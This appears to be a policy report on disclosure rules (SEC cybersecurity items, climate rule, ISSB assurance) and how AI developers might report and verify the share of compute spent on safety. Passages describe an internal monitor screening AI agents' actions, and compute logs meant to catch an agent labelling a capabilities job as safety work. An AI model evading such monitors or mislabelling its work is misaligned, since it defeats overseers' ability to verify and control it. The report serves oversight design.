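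Limited assurance is cheaper, and many companies have collected this kind of data for only a few years. Requiring reasonable assurance might have caused many reports to fail at first. But companies that know they will never face the stricter test have less reason to build systems that could pass it.

Other governments do not require assurance. The ISSB leaves the decision to them, and IAS Plus' *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* lists Canada and Chile among those with no current proposal to make assurance mandatory. A country can therefore adopt the ISSB's standards in full without requiring an independent check of the figures.

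There is some evidence that checking helps. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies that paid for assurance were more likely to restate figures from earlier sustainability reports. The researchers took this as a sign that assurance practitioners had helped to find errors and improve the companies' methods.

This interpretation is plausible, because companies rarely volunteer that last year's figures were wrong. But most of the companies had chosen to buy assurance, and a company that cares enough about its data to pay for a check might also have found more errors on its own. The study also can't show how many errors the practitioners missed. If AI developers begin to publish safety figures, a correction in the second year could still be a better sign than a record with no corrections and no outside check.

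## The SEC's cybersecurity rules: disclosing processes and incidents

The cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted on 26 July 2023 requires listed companies to report serious incidents within days and to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Incidents have a shorter deadline because investors will not want to wait for the next annual report to learn, for example, that hackers have shut down a company's warehouses. Companies already had general duties to disclose material information, and the SEC had issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011 and 2018. The SEC (2023) said the new rule was meant to enhance and standardize what companies disclosed.

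### A clock that starts with a judgement

The first part added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, on which listed US companies report important events between their regular reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The deadline runs from this decision, not from the discovery of the incident, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay", according to staff guidance reproduced by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024). If a company finds an intruder on a Monday and decides on the Thursday of the following week that the incident is material, it must file by the next Wednesday, 16 days after the discovery.

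The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact on the company. The impact doesn't have to be a direct financial loss. SEC staff also expect companies to consider harm to their reputation, lost customers and possible lawsuits.

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. These systems include ones the company uses but does not own, so a break-in at a cloud supplier can count. But the definition would fit some AI accidents badly. If a developer's AI agent broke into another firm's computers without harming the developer's systems, Item 1.05 would probably apply to the victim but not to the developer.

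The second part of the rule added Item 106 to Regulation S-K, the SEC's requirements for the non-financial parts of company filings. Cooley, a law firm, lists what companies have to cover in their annual reports:

- their processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks
- whether any such risks have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to
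- how the board of directors oversees the risks
- management's role in assessing and managing them

This list includes no spending figures, so investors could not calculate what share of its technology budget a company spends on security. A company with ten security staff and one with a thousand could describe their processes in much the same words.

Companies seem to have become more open about who is responsible for cybersecurity. ComplianceHub, a regulatory compliance website, reports that 84 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, name at least one management role that informs the board about cybersecurity, up from 42 percent in 2022. Many of these managers probably had the same job before the rule, so the increase is better evidence of more disclosure than of stronger security.

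### What the SEC dropped, and the fear of helping attackers

The SEC's original proposal, published in March 2022, would have required more detail than the final rules. Banking groups warned that descriptions of how a company was repairing its systems, or how it supervised its suppliers, could guide attackers. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, describes these warnings and acknowledges that the SEC deleted some of the most detailed requirements in response.

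The final Item 1.05 focuses on an incident's material effects rather than the repair work. Its instructions let a company leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses or planned response if publishing them would impede that response. In Item 106, the SEC replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" because it did not want companies to publish operational details that attackers could use. According to JD Supra, the description only needs enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand those processes.

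An AI safety rule could make a similar distinction. A developer would report that users had bypassed a model's safeguards and what harm they did, without publishing how they did it.

The SEC also dropped its plan to make companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, and asked about managers' expertise instead. The National Association of Corporate Directors welcomed the change, according to Inside Cybersecurity, because it thought regulators should not influence board composition. It still worried that companies would have to reveal a break-in before they had time to fix the weakness.

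The SEC's rules let the US Attorney General postpone a filing for up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and extend the delay in stages. AT&T, the first company known to have used this provision, filed in July 2024, 84 days after it discovered that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its customers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought that neither the shorter filings nor the delay solved the problem, because the Attorney General would rarely intervene and attackers could still learn of a weakness that nobody had fixed. A filing that names no system gives attackers little technical help, but the intruders learn from it that the company has noticed them, and other criminals learn that the company is busy.

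### One incident from discovery to amendment

V.F. Corporation, which owns the clothing brands Vans and The North Face, detected intruders on 13 December 2023. They had encrypted some of its systems and stolen data, and the company was having trouble fulfilling orders. It filed under Item 1.05 on 18 December, the day the requirement took effect for most companies. V.F. reported that the incident was having a material impact on its operations, but that it had not yet determined whether the impact on its finances would be material.

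Item 1.05 allows a company to leave out information it doesn't yet have, as long as it says so and amends the filing once it has the information. On 5 January 2024 the SEC's staff wrote to V.F. asking it to describe the affected operations more fully. According to ComplianceHub, the staff also asked the company to consider every kind of material impact, including unfilled orders, damage to its reputation and relations with its suppliers.

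V.F. filed an amendment on 18 January. It estimated that the attackers had stolen the personal data of 35.5 million customers and reported that it had caught up on the delayed orders. It identified no further material impacts.

Investors therefore learned about the disruption within five days, in the middle of the Christmas season, but waited 36 days to learn the size of the theft. If the rule had required a complete account from the start, V.F. would probably have had to stay silent for longer or guess.

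### Two items for two kinds of incident

Eleven companies filed under Item 1.05 in the first 100 days. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found that they tended to report quickly, before analysing the financial impact. In many filings in the first five months, companies stated that they had not yet determined whether the incident was material, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024). Companies may have preferred to report too much rather than risk being accused of reporting too late. But if companies also used Item 1.05 for minor or uncertain incidents, investors could no longer assume that a filing meant a serious incident.

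In May 2024 the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings responded with a public statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He encouraged companies to report incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed under another part of Form 8-K, such as Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. If a company later decides that the incident is material, it still has to file under Item 1.05 within four business days. Debevoise (2025) notes that a company should also use Item 1.05 when an incident is clearly material but its full impact is still unknown, and then amend the filing.

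ComplianceHub's figures show how quickly companies changed their behaviour:

| Period | Filings under Item 1.05 | Filings under Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to the May 2024 guidance | 17 | 6 |
| After the guidance, to 19 January 2025 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 26 | 34 |

In total, 54 companies reported 55 incidents. ComplianceHub is a secondary source, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) found a similar pattern. Of the 41 companies it counted that had reported incidents since April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. The banking associations say that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

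Serious attacks are unlikely to have become so much rarer just as the guidance appeared. Companies were probably reporting the same sort of incidents under a different item. Anyone using the number of Item 1.05 filings to measure serious attacks would have seen an apparent improvement that came from the guidance.

### How informative the filings are

Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024) cites an analysis by BreachRx in which only 16.9 percent of filings gave specific details of an incident's material impact. BreachRx is a vendor in this field, so it may benefit if companies appear to need help. But ComplianceHub similarly reports that about 14 percent of filings, covering nine incidents, stated that the incident was material.

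Both percentages include voluntary filings about incidents that may never have been material, so they make the rule look less effective than it is. But even if all nine of those incidents were among the 26 reported under Item 1.05, they would be only about a third of that group. In amendments, companies usually conclude that there was no material impact. However, Greenberg Traurig found that later filings contained more detail about the affected systems and data than those made just after the rule took effect.

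Share prices are another way to judge whether investors learn anything from the disclosures. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, studied filings under Item 1.05 from 2023 to 2025 and found that prices fell on average, with larger falls at smaller companies. Block compared the closing price on the day before each filing with the price five trading days after it, without subtracting movements in the wider market.

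The data company edgar.tools found that shares fell in the five trading days after 41 of 61 filings, with a median change of −2.4 percent. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. The filings therefore probably contain news that investors care about, though some of the falls could reflect press reports about the same incidents.

### Liability in place of assurance

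The SEC does not require assurance for these disclosures. Its staff read some of them and can ask questions, as they did with V.F. Between May and July 2024, they sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings. Otherwise, the system relies on punishing misleading statements afterwards. Both the SEC and a company's shareholders can sue the company, which can sometimes be liable even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. Statements in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's, carry similar risks.

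In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC about $7 million in total: $4 million from Unisys, $1 million from Avaya, $995,000 from Check Point and $990,000 from Mimecast. All four were victims of an attack in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. The SEC accused them of playing down what had happened. For example, it alleged that Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two actual intrusions. Most of the statements dated from before the 2023 rule, so the SEC relied on older laws against misleading investors.

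SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected that the agency should treat companies hit by cyberattacks as victims of a crime. Their concern is reasonable, but an attack does not excuse what a company later tells investors about it.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself went much further. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, and argued that weak cybersecurity could break the law on internal accounting controls. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including the one about accounting controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). An executive at HackerOne, a security company, told Bloomberg Government that the agency was stepping back from acting as a "cyber auditor" but would still enforce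 accurate disclosure. SolarWinds had also paid $26 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders.

Liability for misstatements encourages companies to be accurate but also to be vague. An AI developer that stated in an SEC filing that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety could be sued if the figure was misleading. If it wrote only that it took safety seriously, shareholders would find it much harder to prove that it had misled them. A standard that defined the figure could reduce this problem, because a developer could then defend itself by showing that it had followed the definition.

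### The banking associations' case for repeal

On 22 May 2025, the five associations behind the later SIFMA letter petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. In April 2026, they repeated the request and also asked the SEC to rescind Item 106.

The associations mainly argue that early publicity interferes with defence. Financial institutions already have to meet at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which let the authorities warn other potential victims before the attackers know they have been noticed. A public filing can alert the attackers too, which leaves the company, the authorities and other potential victims less time to respond. The associations also consider the Attorney General's power to delay a filing too narrow and too complex, because the company has to request the delay while it is still trying to stop the attack.

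Confidential reports are probably more useful than public ones for stopping an attack in progress. But investors do not see them, so they cannot replace Item 1.05 unless the SEC gives up on the rule's original purpose of informing investors.

According to the associations, criminals have also threatened to report companies to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. A company can remove that threat by filing on time, but it may not yet know enough to decide whether it has to file.

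The associations also consider the move towards Item 8.01 a sign that companies can manage without a separate requirement. Another explanation is that the May 2024 guidance worked as intended. Some companies may also report early under the voluntary item because they expect to have to report soon anyway.

Their objections to Item 106 partly conflict. They complain that companies' descriptions of their processes have become too similar to help investors, but also that attackers can use them. Generic text is unlikely to be much use to either group. The associations' most concrete example of how attackers could benefit is that many companies disclose which officers are responsible for cybersecurity, which could help a criminal impersonate those officers.

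If the SEC keeps the rule, the associations want it to cover only incidents that cause actual harm and significant disruption, as a rule for banks already does. They also want explicit legal protection for forward-looking statements about an incident, such as estimates of its eventual cost. This would make companies more willing to publish early estimates, but it would also reduce the legal risk of publishing careless ones.

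Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation responded to the petition with a joint letter on 17 July 2025. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists only two other responses, from a manufacturers' association and the head of a bank.

A good reason to keep Item 1.05 is that managers have an incentive to delay disclosing bad news. Without the item, companies could still report incidents under Item 8.01, but they would have no fixed deadline. People who bought shares before an incident was disclosed would pay too much for them.

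### The review of Regulation S-K

Paul Atkins, who became chair of the SEC in April 2025, wants companies to disclose only what is financially material to investors. In January 2026 the SEC asked for suggestions on how to achieve this in Regulation S-K. By late November it had proposed changes to several requirements, including those on executive pay, but apparently none to Item 106 or Item 1.05, so both are still in force as of December 2026.

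In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects some of the proposed rules to be finalized in early 2027, but doubts that all the changes will survive the next change of administration. One proposal would give every newly listed company at least five years of lighter disclosure requirements. That could include a frontier AI developer, even one already among the most valuable companies on the market.

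The SEC is also unlikely to write a similar rule for AI soon. According to the SIFMA letter, Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, on the grounds that existing rules already cover material information.

### Why the climate rule never took effect

The SEC's climate rule, adopted in March 2024, would have required listed companies to report their climate-related risks, what they were doing about them and, in many cases, their greenhouse gas emissions. Opponents soon sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while it defended the case. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025, that the court put the case on hold that September until the agency decided what to do, and that the SEC proposed rescinding the rule on 29 May 2026.

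More than 19,000 people and organizations commented before the 3 August deadline, most of them using one of three form letters. The latest step seems to be the SEC's 31 August report to the court that it was still reviewing the comments. The rule is therefore suspended but not yet repealed.

Many opponents argue that the SEC never had the authority to adopt its climate disclosure rule. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Tells SEC* (2026) contends that Congress did not authorize climate disclosure in securities laws written in the 1930s, and that the rule's real purpose was to cut emissions. Supporters reply that climate risks affect companies' value. Common Dreams' *SEC Urged to End Trump Push to Eliminate Climate Disclosure Rules* quotes several consumer and environmental groups who say investors need the information.

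The SEC's legal authority cannot fully explain why the cybersecurity rule survived, because that rule faced a similar objection. According to DLA Piper, Peirce argued in 2023 that the rule exceeded the SEC's powers because it was not tied to financial materiality. Uyeda also opposed the rule, but as acting chair in early 2025 he left it in place while ending the SEC's defence of the climate rule.

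Timing probably mattered more. The cybersecurity rule did not face a comparable court challenge, and an attempt in Congress to overturn it failed. By the time the SEC's leadership changed in January 2025, companies had been complying for over a year and had set up procedures for it. No company had yet filed a report under the climate rule, so repealing it would disrupt very little.

The cybersecurity and climate rules also differed in cost. The cybersecurity rule mostly requires companies to describe things they already know, whereas many would have had to collect new data to report their emissions. State financial officers cite the SEC's estimate that repealing the climate rules could save about $4.9 billion a year, in a letter published in Blaze News' *17 state officials ask Trump to slash Biden-era climate rules* (2026).

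Like the climate rule, a compulsory figure for AI safety effort would require companies to collect new data and could be challenged as an attempt to protect the public rather than investors. It might fare better in court if it covered only the developer's own work. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let California require companies to report scope 1 and 2 emissions, but blocked its scope 3 requirement partly because those emissions come from independent third parties.

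Companies can still be liable for misleading statements they publish voluntarily after a disclosure rule is repealed. National Law Review's *SEC Climate Rule Rescission* (2026) points out that the laws against misleading investors will still apply to climate statements, including those on companies' websites. Without the rule, however, a company can lower its legal risk by publishing less.

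## Anthropic's published share of computing power for safety

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily published an estimate of how much of its computing power went to safety, calculated under rules it wrote itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the estimate alongside two other measurements, on how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI and how well people can oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to update the figures regularly, according to a Reuters report by Soni.

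Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying AI's risks, addressing them, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Outsiders cannot check this claim because it gives no unit or total. They can at least debate the September estimate, which gives both.

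### What the 6 percent covers

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July 2026. R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve customers. If R&D took 55 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in Gan's model, safety work would have taken about 3.3 percent of the total.

The estimate also depends on how Anthropic classified work that advanced both safety and capability. Soni reports that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced the two equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. This rule lowers the safety share, but readers can't tell by how much without knowing how much compute fell into that category. The rule would hardly matter if the category made up 1 percent of research compute, but at 20 percent it would matter more than anything else in the calculation.

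The rule resolves ties, but someone still has to decide which projects are tied. Anthropic has said, for example, that it is improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise, to make the models better aligned. Better training data could also make a model more capable. One engineer might consider safety the larger benefit while another might call it a tie, so the category of the whole project would depend on who classified it.

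It would therefore help to know who or what sorted the workloads, but the reports by Soni and Business Today don't describe this step. Engineers who label their own jobs know them best, but may have a favourable view of what the jobs are for. An AI classifier would be more consistent, though it could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

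A safety share measured over a single week also depends on what else the laboratory is running at the time. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety. If it then starts a training run that uses another 100 units a week, the safety share falls to 3 percent even though safety researchers still use 6 units. Statisticians who follow the Frascati Manual avoid much of this problem by measuring R&D over a full year. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose a flattering week, but it could remove the suspicion by fixing the dates of future samples in advance or reporting a quarterly average.

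### Three readings of 12 percent

Journalists interpreted Anthropic's second published percentage, about 12, in three ways. Soni, Business Today and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* present it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D made up 12 percent of all AI R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Bloomberg's Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

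The 12 percent is very probably safety's share within AI-driven research. Three of the five reports agree on this, and it would also explain Ghaffary's range, with 6 percent as the share for all research and 12 percent as the share for one type. Only EconoTimes reads the figure differently, and its report came out more than five weeks after Anthropic's post. Its reading has some basis, though, because it notes that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require knowing how much the agents already use.

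Readers also cannot test the two versions against Anthropic's better-known finding that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D. According to Mint, Anthropic based that number on work records such as Slack messages. It covers tasks rather than compute, and August rather than July.

The readings imply quite different splits of safety compute between AI-driven and other research. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of compute for AI R&D in the sample week, 60 of them for safety. If AI-driven research took 250 units and 12 percent of those were for safety, then 30 units of safety work were AI-driven. The other 30 were part of the remaining 750 units of research, where safety's share was only 4 percent. In the EconoTimes version, AI-driven research used 120 units, and any number of them up to 60 could have been for safety.

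Ghaffary's wording changes the denominator to all computing resources. With the proportions from Gan's model, the company would have used about 1,800 units in total, and 12 percent of that is nearly 220 units. A reader could therefore conclude that Anthropic had used more than three times as much compute on safety as it reported. Both journalists were describing the same post, and the misunderstanding could arise without anyone being dishonest. A standard could make it less likely by requiring companies to print the denominator next to every percentage, or to publish the underlying quantities.

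Safety monitoring is also narrower than safety work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any time in August, and a monitor screened each action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. According to Mint, a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

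A standard would have to specify whether the compute used to run such monitors counts as safety R&D. Under the Frascati Manual, developing a better monitor could be research, but operating an existing one would be routine. This distinction matters more as the number of agents grows, because a developer that counted the monitors' compute could report a higher safety share without doing any more safety research.

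### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus contains far more about a company's resources than a blog post does, so it would be a good place to disclose the share of computing power used for safety.

According to the newsletter thezvi's detailed review of the filing, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The newsletter also quotes The Wall Street Journal's report on the draft, which said Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. The company had also committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

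None of these amounts separates safety from other work, and combining them with the share that Anthropic published in September would not give a reliable estimate of safety spending. If the company spent $7.3 billion on compute in half a year, 6 percent would be $438 million. But the 6 percent applies only to research compute, which would reduce the estimate to about $240 million using Gan's proportions. Even that estimate applies a share from one week in July to the previous six months.

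In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the personal blog Tech Trenches. It also disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. thezvi thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

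The test of financial materiality should produce roughly this result. Investors want to know whether safety work will slow the company's growth, and a delay to its next model is more direct evidence of that than the share of compute it uses for safety.

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see when training begins. It still infers that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much safety work took place during any delay.

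### Moving staff, and a label with consequences

Anthropic gave some information about staff at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on how to regulate AI, described what the company was doing voluntarily. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

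A hundred people are about 2 percent of the 5,300 employees in the prospectus. Without the number who already did such work, readers cannot tell whether the increase is, for example, from 5 to 7 percent of staff or from 30 to 32 percent. Many of the 5,300 probably do no research, so the increase would be larger as a share of researchers. Some of the projects also have both safety and commercial purposes. For example, Anthropic is moving research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, which may keep dangerous technology away from criminals but also keeps valuable technology away from competitors.

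In the same announcement, Anthropic said it will experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, so the "safety" label helps determine which work can use the model during the waiting period.

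A researcher whose project serves both purposes now has a reason to call it safety work, because the project can then use the best model two weeks earlier. Research tax reliefs create a similar incentive, though the reward is money instead of time. Anthropic could limit the problem by applying the rule it used for compute, so that a project that serves both purposes equally would have to wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. That decision would matter more under the legislation Amodei wants, which would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

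### What OpenAI has published

Business Today reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could publish comparable measurements but acknowledges that no standard method exists. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its AI and said it would publish such reports regularly. These reports describe incidents, so they contain little information about how much effort went into prevention.

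OpenAI has also proposed perplexity as a measure of capability that developers could share. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that lower values mean better predictions. On the company's main evaluation data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI published these numbers even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

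A falling perplexity shows that pretraining is improving, but not what share of research compute the developer puts into safety, so it cannot replace Anthropic's figure. Publishing both would be more useful than publishing either alone, since a constant safety share is less reassuring when capabilities are improving quickly. Developers would also have to test their models on the same text for their perplexities to be comparable.

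### Who could check the share

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says their tasks will include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring "key metrics such as the ones in this piece", which in principle include the compute share. Monitoring could mean anything from reading a dashboard to reclassifying a sample of computing jobs, and only the latter would resemble the work behind reasonable assurance.

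Two reviews by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, show what independent evaluators might contribute. In May, METR (2026) published an assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about the risks of automated AI research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, which the reviewers thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

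An accountant who checked only whether Anthropic had added up the survey answers correctly would have missed all of this. Someone checking a compute share would likewise need to ask whether the boundary rule makes sense, as well as whether the company followed it.

METR had much deeper access for its later review, published in November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They assessed the speed of progress and AI's part in it, so their review does not confirm the 6 percent figure.

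Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A single percentage for safety would give those developers little help in building a better model, so his argument is weaker for that figure than for the list of projects behind it. Evaluators would need to see that list but might not be able to publish it.

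McCandlish also said that the review was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, but the companies it works with give it access to their models at no charge. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may worry about losing it.

A legal duty could make the check depend less on goodwill. Annual audits are due to begin in Illinois in 2028, but they would help only if they covered the compute share. An auditor testing whether a developer followed its own safety plan has no reason to recalculate a percentage the plan doesn't mention. Dean and Larsen propose that a third-party auditor verify the compute disclosure itself.

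## Two proposals for common AI disclosures

Anthropic wrote its own rules for measuring safety compute because the industry had no common ones. Two proposals from 2026 would fill different parts of that gap. The *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a July draft from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. It covers what any company could report about AI in its ordinary financial and sustainability reports. In November, Dean and Larsen made a much narrower proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. AI developers would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

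### What companies were already reporting

Before drafting its recommendations, the Partnership reviewed what companies were already publishing. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, November 2025) examined 50 companies, most of them very large. Half were technology companies and half came from other industries, such as banking, health care and retail. The review covered more than 200 documents, drawn from the latest financial, sustainability and AI reports available in July 2025. It excluded websites and publicity material.

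For each topic, the reviewers recorded whether a company covered it and in which kind of report. Coverage varied widely:

| Topic | All companies | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws and regulations | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Risk of security breaches and system failures | 80% | 92% | 68% |
| Fairness, bias and discrimination | 64% | 80% | 48% |
| Effects on jobs | 32% | 44% | 20% |
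| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 30% | 44% | 16% |
| Effects on global or national security | 6% | 12% | 0% |

Companies were most likely to cover the topics that could cost them money. In their financial reports, 82 percent mentioned legal risk, but none did so in an AI report. Fairness appeared more often in AI reports than in financial ones. An investor who read only a company's financial report could therefore get a quite different idea of its problems than a campaigner who read only its AI report. Only three of the 50 companies, all in technology, covered AI's effects on global or national security, which include some of the dangers that safety researchers worry about most.

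These percentages probably overstate how well the companies disclose, because the reviewers counted borderline cases as coverage and did not score quality. The reviewers thought the quantity of disclosure had grown faster than its quality. Reports often lacked quantitative metrics and contained little about the risks of specific AI models. The reviewers also concluded that companies needed better guidance, but this carries less weight because the Partnership already planned to write some. They removed the companies' names, so outsiders can't check the results or look up a particular developer.

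### Adding AI to existing reports

The Partnership on AI's draft is meant to help companies apply the standards they already use, none of which has a topic for AI. The Partnership did not want to create another standard.

Suppose a European bank finds that its AI lending model wrongly refuses people from certain neighbourhoods. If the problem is material and the EU's standards do not cover it in enough detail, the bank must write its own disclosure. Under the ISSB's standards, it would report how lawsuits or lost customers could affect its finances, either as a separate AI risk or with its other lending risks. SASB's standards encourage companies to add matters missing from their industry's list. Under GRI's standards, the bank would treat the harm to applicants as a material topic and choose its own disclosures. In each case, the draft gives the bank a list of points to consider.

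The list has the same four parts as the ISSB's standards, under slightly different names. Under governance, a company would explain which directors oversee AI, what expertise they have and whether executives' performance reviews take AI failures into account. Under strategy, it would describe how AI affects both its business and other people. A company that sells AI for risky uses such as policing might also report how much of its revenue comes from them. The third part covers how the company finds, ranks and deals with AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, including what would bring an issue to the board's attention and who carries out audits. The fourth covers metrics and targets.

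The item closest to safety effort is in the third part. Companies are to consider disclosing the resources ("people, budget, and time") they allocate to assessing, managing and disclosing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. Suppose a developer has 40 people testing its models for dangerous abilities, 20 preparing its reports on AI and 300 looking for new commercial uses. It could report all 360, because new uses are opportunities, or only the 40, or it could write that it devotes significant resources to responsible AI. The draft has no boundary rule excluding any of these answers. This item also doesn't mention compute, though a company could include the cost in its budget.

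The item is also outside the part on metrics, so a company can answer it without giving a number. Even the metrics part only lists suggestions for what to measure, such as incidents and audit results. The Partnership on AI explains that metrics for AI are still at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are hard to quantify. This caution is reasonable, because one compulsory metric would be hard to write for both a supermarket and a frontier developer. But it does little to fix the lack of numbers that the Partnership found in its own review.

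The draft also lets each company decide what is material, which it should do using the definition in its local law or chosen standard. A developer reporting only to investors might decide that the size of its safety team is immaterial, while one that follows GRI's standards might publish it, and both would be following the recommendations. The Partnership on AI also advises companies to disregard any requirement in a standard that would produce immaterial information, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters.

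By the Partnership's own account, safety researchers use other documents more than the reports it wants to improve. According to an annex to the draft, SEC filings are a primary source for investors, regulators and insurers but are of limited use to safety researchers, who depend more on incident reports and model cards. Model cards describe how an individual AI model works and how it performed in tests. The draft could therefore make companies' reports more informative without giving safety researchers much of the information they want.

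### Why Dean and Larsen want compute figures

Dean and Larsen want companies to "pace" AI, meaning to delay when models reach a given level of capability, by moving compute out of capabilities research. Their proposed disclosures would show whether a company had done so.

A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing plan needs such figures, even if it does not limit compute directly. For example, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. To verify the wait, an inspector would have to know that none of the company's computers were running the model for that purpose. If the records omitted some computers, the company could use those to break its promise.

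Lifland also explains why counting only the compute for large training runs would not be enough. A company that delays those runs but keeps developing better algorithms accumulates unused improvements. Someone could steal them during the delay, and the company could make a sudden leap once it is allowed to resume large runs. The figures therefore need to include compute for the smaller experiments in which researchers develop new methods.

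### From computing logs to a published share

Dean and Larsen's method starts by logging every job. For a research job, the record would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It would also link to the AI agent that started the job and to any agents or jobs the job itself started. These links would help an auditor who found, for instance, that an agent working on a capabilities project had started a job labelled as safety. For a customer's request, the developer would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether it later trained on the exchange. It would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed not to store that customer's data.

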